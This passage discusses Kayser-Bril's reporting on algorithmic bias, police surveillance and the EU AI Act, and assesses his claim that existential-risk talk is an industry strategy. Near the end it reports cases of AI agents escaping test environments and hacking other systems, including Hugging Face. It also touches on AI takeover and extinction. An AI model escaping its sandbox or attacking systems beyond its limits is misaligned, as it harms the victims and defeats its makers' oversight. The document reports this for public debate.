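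Access to public data has also been slow, partly because platforms dispute what counts as public. A platform that breaks the DSA risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On November 30, 2026, it accepted commitments from Meta that, judging by the title of its announcement, deal with other complaints from the same case (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). X has until January 2027 to carry out its own plan for researchers' access (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*,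 2026).

Weller advised combining legal requests with scraping and data donations. Six years after the Instagram project, its method is still one of the few that work without the platform's consent.

### Content moderation

Platforms also use software to decide which posts to remove. Kayser-Bril's Instagram article describes two ads that the platform refused. One showed a boy with the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, and Instagram classified it as violent. The other showed a yoga teacher in a side crane pose, and Instagram treated it as profanity. Neither person was white, but Kayser-Bril acknowledges that two cases cannot show whether such mistakes affect some groups more often.

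AlgorithmWatch ran a more systematic test in 2020, on Perspective, a Google service that estimates how likely a comment is to be "toxic", meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes 198 phrases in English, French and German that differed in how the writer identified themselves. A harmless sentence of agreement scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man". A sentence in which a gay man introduced his story scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

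The likely reason is that the training data contained many comments that used these words as insults. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) later found that Perspective rates German text in general as more toxic, which may explain part of the German result. This would raise all the German scores but would not explain why "gay" raised them more than other words.

The harm depends on the thresholds each website sets. If a website hides only comments scoring above 80%, all of these sentences stay up, but if it sends everything above 30% to a moderator, several become false positives. The filter also missed real insults. Replacing the "d" in "stupid" with an identical-looking Roman numeral cut one comment's score from 93% to 24%.

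### Police face recognition

Kayser-Bril and three contributors in other countries asked police forces whether they used face recognition. Kayser-Bril's *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, last updated in June 2020, reports that of the 25 EU member states they reviewed, at least 11 had a police force that used it and eight planned to introduce it. Spain and Belgium did not allow it yet, and two forces had not answered. This adds up to only 23 countries, and the article does not account for the other two. The count of 11 is a minimum because many countries have several police forces. Finland's and Croatia's police treated the names of their suppliers as classified, and a spokesperson for Lithuania's police would not say whether it used the technology.

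Kayser-Bril warns that even very accurate software will flag innocent people. If 10,000 people whom the police are not looking for pass a camera, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, it will flag 100. The arithmetic is right, but he derives the 1% from a system that is "99% accurate", and accuracy does not determine the false-positive rate. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, while the false-positive rate is the share of people not wanted by the police who get flagged. If 100 wanted people were among the 10,000 others, software that never flagged anybody would be right about 10,000 people out of 10,100. It would be 99% accurate and have a false-positive rate of zero, but it would miss every wanted person.

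The number of false matches also depends on the size of the police database. The Dutch police could search pictures of 1.3 million people. Software that wrongly matches two faces once in a million comparisons would produce an average of 1.3 false matches per search of that database.

In two field tests, most of the alerts sent to officers were wrong. In London, two of the 104 matches in a 2018 trial were correct. In Buenos Aires, 226 of 1,227 alerts over three months were correct, so about four in five were wrong. These figures show how often an alert is mistaken, which is what matters to the person an officer stops. Calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of people who passed the cameras.

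Some of the wrongful arrests in Buenos Aires would not count as errors by the software. Police arrested one person over a 2004 court order because nobody had canceled the warrant after a court dismissed the case. A typo in an ID number led to another arrest.

### Computer vision and crime prediction

Other police software searches for suspicious behavior instead of known faces. Developers train it on scenes they consider normal and scenes they consider abnormal, and it looks for patterns that separate the two. For his April 2020 report on these systems, Kayser-Bril also questioned the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, which supplied Mannheim. The institute answered that its software analyzes three-dimensional models of bodies and never uses skin tone. This is a better argument than BriefCam's, because a model of a moving body contains no skin color. But software may still have more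 trouble detecting some bodies than others, and people with a disability may move in ways it has learned to treat as abnormal. The institute gave no details of its training data.

In Poland, officials told AlgorithmWatch the details were confidential, although the police had printed them in their own magazine, which is available online. A spokesperson for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights said authorities should assess such systems for bias before using them, but knew of no authority that had done so.

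Swiss police had used the prediction software Precobs for years. It looks for clusters of recent burglaries to identify where officers should patrol more, on the assumption that burglars often return to the same small area. Burglaries fell, but the decline was not evidence that the software worked. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* (2023), Basel-Land stopped using it in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's requirements for crime analysis. Burglaries in Switzerland rose again in 2022 and 2023.

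Kayser-Bril's *Swiss police automated crime predictions but has little to show for it* also reports that only one in five of those who reoffended had been in the highest category of ROS, the prisoner-rating tool. Since a quarter of the people in that category reoffended, the real false-positive rate can be estimated. If 100 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffended, 20 of them would have been in the top category. That category would then hold 80 people, 60 of whom did not reoffend. These 60 are 6.7% of the 900 prisoners who did not reoffend. With 300 reoffenders, the rate would be about 26%. Both rates are far below Kayser-Bril's 75%. His criticism still holds, because the tool missed four out of five reoffenders and was wrong about three out of four of the people it ranked as most dangerous.

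He also argues that predicting individual behavior is probably impossible. He cites an experiment in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for teenagers, such as school performance and eviction, from thousands of data points about each child. No team did well, and machine learning did no better than simple statistics. Crime was not among the outcomes, but the Swiss researcher who took part thought the result probably applied to it too.

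### The Austrian employment service

In October 2019, the Austrian employment service AMS was about to score every job seeker in the country. It would use statistical models built from past employment records to sort people into three groups. Group A would need no help, group B might benefit from retraining, and group C, with the worst prospects, would get less support than B. Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that one of the published models gave negative weights to women, disabled people and people over 30. The same model also gave a negative weight to women with children, but not to men with children.

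A woman could therefore end up in a lower group than a man with the same qualifications. Two legal scholars told Kayser-Bril that this was probably unlawful discrimination. But a lower score does not always mean less help, because a woman who drops from A to B gains access to retraining, while one who drops from B to C loses it. AMS board member Johannes Kopf replied that women were underrepresented in group C and that the agency had committed half its resources to supporting them. Outsiders would have needed to know how many women were close to each threshold to check whether the system would hurt women on balance. AMS released only two of its 96 models.

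Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. On September 1, 2025, a court ruled that it complied with the GDPR because AMS staff could overrule the score and made the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). AMS had already deleted everything, an investment of about 2.5 million euros, and Kopf said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

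The ruling does not refute Kayser-Bril's article, which was mainly about discrimination law. Catherine Barnard, a law professor at Cambridge, had told him that the caseworkers' discretion "would be no defense" under that law.

### A public register

Kayser-Bril's survey of face recognition ends with a demand for a register of all automated decision-making processes. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems in the EU according to their risk, only partly meets this demand. It requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Police, migration and border authorities register theirs in a non-public section, so a reporter repeating the survey would still have to ask each police force. Simple formulas may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and the Act does not bind Swiss cantons.

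A public register of the systems that authorities own would also not show whether they had used one in a particular case. Justyna Gospodinov, who co-directs a Swiss organization for victims of domestic violence, told Kayser-Bril that when a woman comes to her organization, it does not know whether the police used the Dyrias software to assess the woman's partner. A register entry would show only that the canton owns the software.

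## His views on the AI Act and on existential risk

Many of Kayser-Bril's investigations ended with a company or police force that did not have to answer his questions. For several years he hoped European law would change this, but he has since lost much of that hope. In 2026 he partly blamed the AI industry's talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization.

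### The AI Act in his year-end reviews

In *The year that was not saved by automated systems*, Kayser-Bril wrote that nobody had reined in algorithms in 2021 but that 2022 might be different. A year later, in *The year automated systems might have been regulated*, he again put regulation in the future, writing that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act could together bring a new standard of transparency. The draft AI Act would put high-risk systems in a public register and ban some others.

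He thought that everything depended on enforcement, and after the GDPR he saw little reason for optimism. In 2022 the French, Greek and Italian data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects faces from the internet for police searches, 20 million euros, but Clearview did not pay. When European regulators ruled against personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram that December, Meta's shares fell by 6% and recovered within a week. He took this as a sign that investors did not expect the law to change Meta's business. Share prices also reflect other news, but they are at least one way to measure how seriously investors take a regulation.

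In *The year we waited for action*, written at the end of 2023, Kayser-Bril called his own forecast too optimistic. He had asked PimEyes, a face search engine, to delete his pictures, and when PimEyes did not, he complained to Berlin's data protection authority in January. By December he had received only an acknowledgment. EU negotiators had just agreed on the principles of the AI Act. The details were not yet public, but he judged that the Act would fall far short of what people needed. He objected above all to live face recognition. As he understood the deal, police could use it only against terrorist threats or to find missing persons, but he predicted that this would come to mean "everywhere, all the time".

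The exceptions in the final Act are wider than the ones he described, because police may also search for suspects in certain serious crimes. The Act also normally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use in advance, a safeguard he did not mention.

In *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang*, published in October 2025, Kayser-Bril expected the technology to spread "despite or because of the AI Act". He noted that police in Sweden, France and Slovenia had used biometric recognition before asking for permission. He should have explained "because of" more fully. A ban with exceptions can give police a legal route to a technology they previously used on doubtful grounds.

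Most of that article is about why police want such systems, since numerous studies found no effect on crime except in car parks. Kayser-Bril argues that European governments now turn to biometrics for the same reason that William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, did in the 1860s. Herschel took Indians' fingerprints on contracts and pension claims because he trusted neither the people nor their institutions. Kayser-Bril's conclusion is a guess about motives. He rejects a few other explanations and keeps the remaining one, without citing a police chief or a document that supports it. He reasons in a similar way about the AI industry.

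### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The Act mostly regulates AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of faces from the internet and, with the exceptions above, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding on loans, are legal but subject to strict requirements. Most other systems face few duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. Governments and the European Parliament added it while negotiating the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

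In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation the Commission had proposed in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which were due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. One official reason is that the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The amendment also added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

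Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That makes sense from her side of the debate, since the requirements mostly remain. The delay matters more to the people in Kayser-Bril's investigations. A woman whom recruitment software ranks below an equally qualified man has to wait another 16 months for these rules, although discrimination law already protects her.

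### The argument of April 2026

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published on April 17, 2026, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins his case against the AI industry with tobacco. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss their response to scientific findings about smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and this helped them hold off regulation. Other industries copied them. In a trial in March 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube still argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

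Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new, which even the nuclear industry never tried. They warn that their products might one day wipe out civilization, instead of playing down the danger.

He finds the warnings about existential risk insincere because the people who issued them did not act on them. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused development. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and information pollution, and the draft AI Act threatened the companies' profits. By talking about a future catastrophe, the executives could make those problems seem small and present themselves as the only people able to control their inventions.

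Finally, he writes that until a few years ago, official documents on AI risk dealt with proven risks, and he gives a US example from 2016 and a European one from 2021. But in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised American companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to water down the AI Act.

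He thinks the executives may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but that they more likely noticed how powerful the story was and used it.

Part of this goes back to his 2023 review, where he called von der Leyen's sentence about extinction probably the year's most significant setback. He blamed an ideology then, the belief that AI might become godlike, but by 2026 he was describing such talk as a strategy. Someone can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it, but a believer should accept burdensome limits that a strategist would avoid.

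### How well the history holds up

The March 2023 letter is weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it and asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not for a halt to all new language models. The signatories included Musk, the head of Stability AI, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so they cannot be accused of breaking a promise to pause. Musk is a better example for Kayser-Bril, because he was setting up his AI company, xAI, at the time and released its first chatbot that November.

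The leaders of all three companies did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Kayser-Bril describes it as a letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published it, and hundreds of researchers signed it, many with no AI product to sell.

His American example is wrong. The White House's 2016 report on AI discusses machines that escape human control and leave humanity "extinct at worst". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a Californian institute that has long worked on this danger, quotes the passage at length. The White House nevertheless concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", so he is right that they did not shape policy. His European example is sound, since the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses and had no category for machines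 that escape control.

MIRI also reprints comments that companies and lobby groups sent to the White House that year. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of the technology, as Kayser-Bril would expect an industry to do. But Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding for research on keeping future systems in line with their users' values. OpenAI was therefore raising long-term concerns years before there was an AI Act to divert attention from.

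Von der Leyen's speech is the most important evidence, and it only partly supports Kayser-Bril. *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) contains both the extinction warning and the praise for voluntary rules. Between the two, however, she told Parliament to focus on adopting the AI Act "as soon as possible". She also called for an international panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel. She wanted European companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it became binding, not as a substitute for it.

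It is harder to tell which watering down Kayser-Bril means. If he means the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed it more than two years after the speech, not a few months. If he means the negotiations of late 2023, they produced a law with a whole chapter on general-purpose models, the kind OpenAI sells. The 2026 changes more likely originate in an earlier part of the same speech, on the economy, where von der Leyen promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25% and announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on competitiveness. Raposo connects the Omnibus to Draghi's ideas and to a vocabulary of simplification and competitiveness, which have little to do with extinction.

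Kayser-Bril also says that Musk had used the trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop in 2013 to block California's high-speed railway. Musk may well have intended this, but California began building the line in 2015.

### Whether companies benefit

Warnings about extinction can help a company attract investors, because they imply that its product is powerful. But if these warnings were good for the industry as a whole, more of its leaders would make them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that people overhyped it.

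Sam Altman's record can be read both ways. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That suggests he believed it, since he did not yet have an AI company of his own to promote. He talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew, which is odd if the topic was good for business. But when California considered binding rules against AI catastrophes in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed them. This supports a narrower version of Kayser-Bril's claim, that some companies were more willing to discuss catastrophic risk than to accept a law about it.

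### Whether the talk distracts from present harms

In a 2025 article in the journal *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

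*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a test of messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective themes. The authors take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to act on it, so they had no incentive to find this result. They add that bias can also seem abstract, which fits Kayser-Bril's remark that statistical biases are hard to relate to.

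Neither study settles his point, because he is mainly concerned with politicians. A minister has limited time, so a summit on extinction may replace one on welfare algorithms even if voters care about both. The Act gives mixed evidence. Almost all its bans target harms that already happen, and lawmakers added another ban in 2026. But they postponed the rules for recruitment and credit scoring, while those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. That order would support his argument if anyone could show that fear of extinction caused it, but the missing standards are a simpler explanation.

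### Whether the risk is real

Kayser-Bril says that the executives rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, but he does not elaborate. The rest of his article is about their motives, which cannot settle whether AI poses an existential risk. Tobacco executives had an obvious motive to deny that smoking kills, but medical research proved them wrong. An AI executive may likewise gain from a warning that is true.

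The comparison with tobacco weakens his argument. Cigarette companies disputed the findings of independent scientists, whereas prominent scientists outside the AI companies, such as Bengio, share the executives' concern, though other experts disagree.

The concern is also older than the companies. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, recalls that about twenty people near San Francisco were already worried about it in 2009, before DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) started. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, whose median answer gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Her account disproves the popular idea that executives invented the danger. Kayser-Bril says only that they exploited it, and one of the comments on Grace's post draws the same distinction.

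His record is a reason to be cautious about his confidence. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched, he wrote that new tools rarely transform society and that he had found no documented use of the language model GPT-3 outside niche apps. A year later he reported that ChatGPT and similar tools had hundreds of millions of users, and attributed the breakthrough to marketing.

### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

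AlgorithmWatch as an organization is more careful. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of debate. Kayser-Bril did not co-write the paper, and his own article does not concede that long-term risks should be taken seriously.

Loi and colleagues mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They object to its use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The policy saves 1,000 lives in expected value, so it ranks above one that certainly saves 900 people now. Loi and colleagues argue that the probabilities are only opinions collected from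 experts, and that such calculations cannot account for rights or dignity.

This is a good argument against multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, but it is weaker against people who think the danger is large and near. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss would be about 80 million people, even without counting future generations. That 1% would still be an opinion, but governments also have to plan for nuclear war without past nuclear wars from which to calculate the odds.

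The paper also argues that extinction is a financially convenient risk for companies to worry about, because it either never happens or makes profits irrelevant. This argument was more persuasive before executives began to ask for limits on their own work.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, three months after Kayser-Bril's article, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with external evaluators inside the companies and limits on unchecked progress. Hendrix (2026) reports in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that Altman and Musk endorsed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei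 proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

This is hard to reconcile with a strategy for avoiding regulation. A six-week pause is short, but it is more than Kayser-Bril found in 2023.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, offered a different cynical explanation. Hendrix quotes him accusing the companies of wanting to form a cartel and of fearing lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Axios reported that he later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of catastrophe helps companies escape rules, whereas Sacks thinks it helps them obtain rules that hurt their competitors. Both could be right about different companies or different years. But if opposing a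 law and asking for one both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the charge. A fairer test is whether a company accepts limits that hurt it more than they hurt its rivals.

Events during the year also made Kayser-Bril's distinction between documented and future risks less clear. In December, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaping test environments and hacking other systems. One victim of OpenAI's agents was the AI company Hugging Face. These attacks are documented harms with identifiable victims, just as discriminatory job ads are. They are also small examples of software acting outside the limits its makers set, which people worried about extinction have warned about, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

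Kayser-Bril had come close to this subject himself in another essay, which AlgorithmWatch lists among his recent work. He argued that AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters, such as people losing data after trusting a chatbot with their computer. The essay's summary includes a reasonable call for more research.
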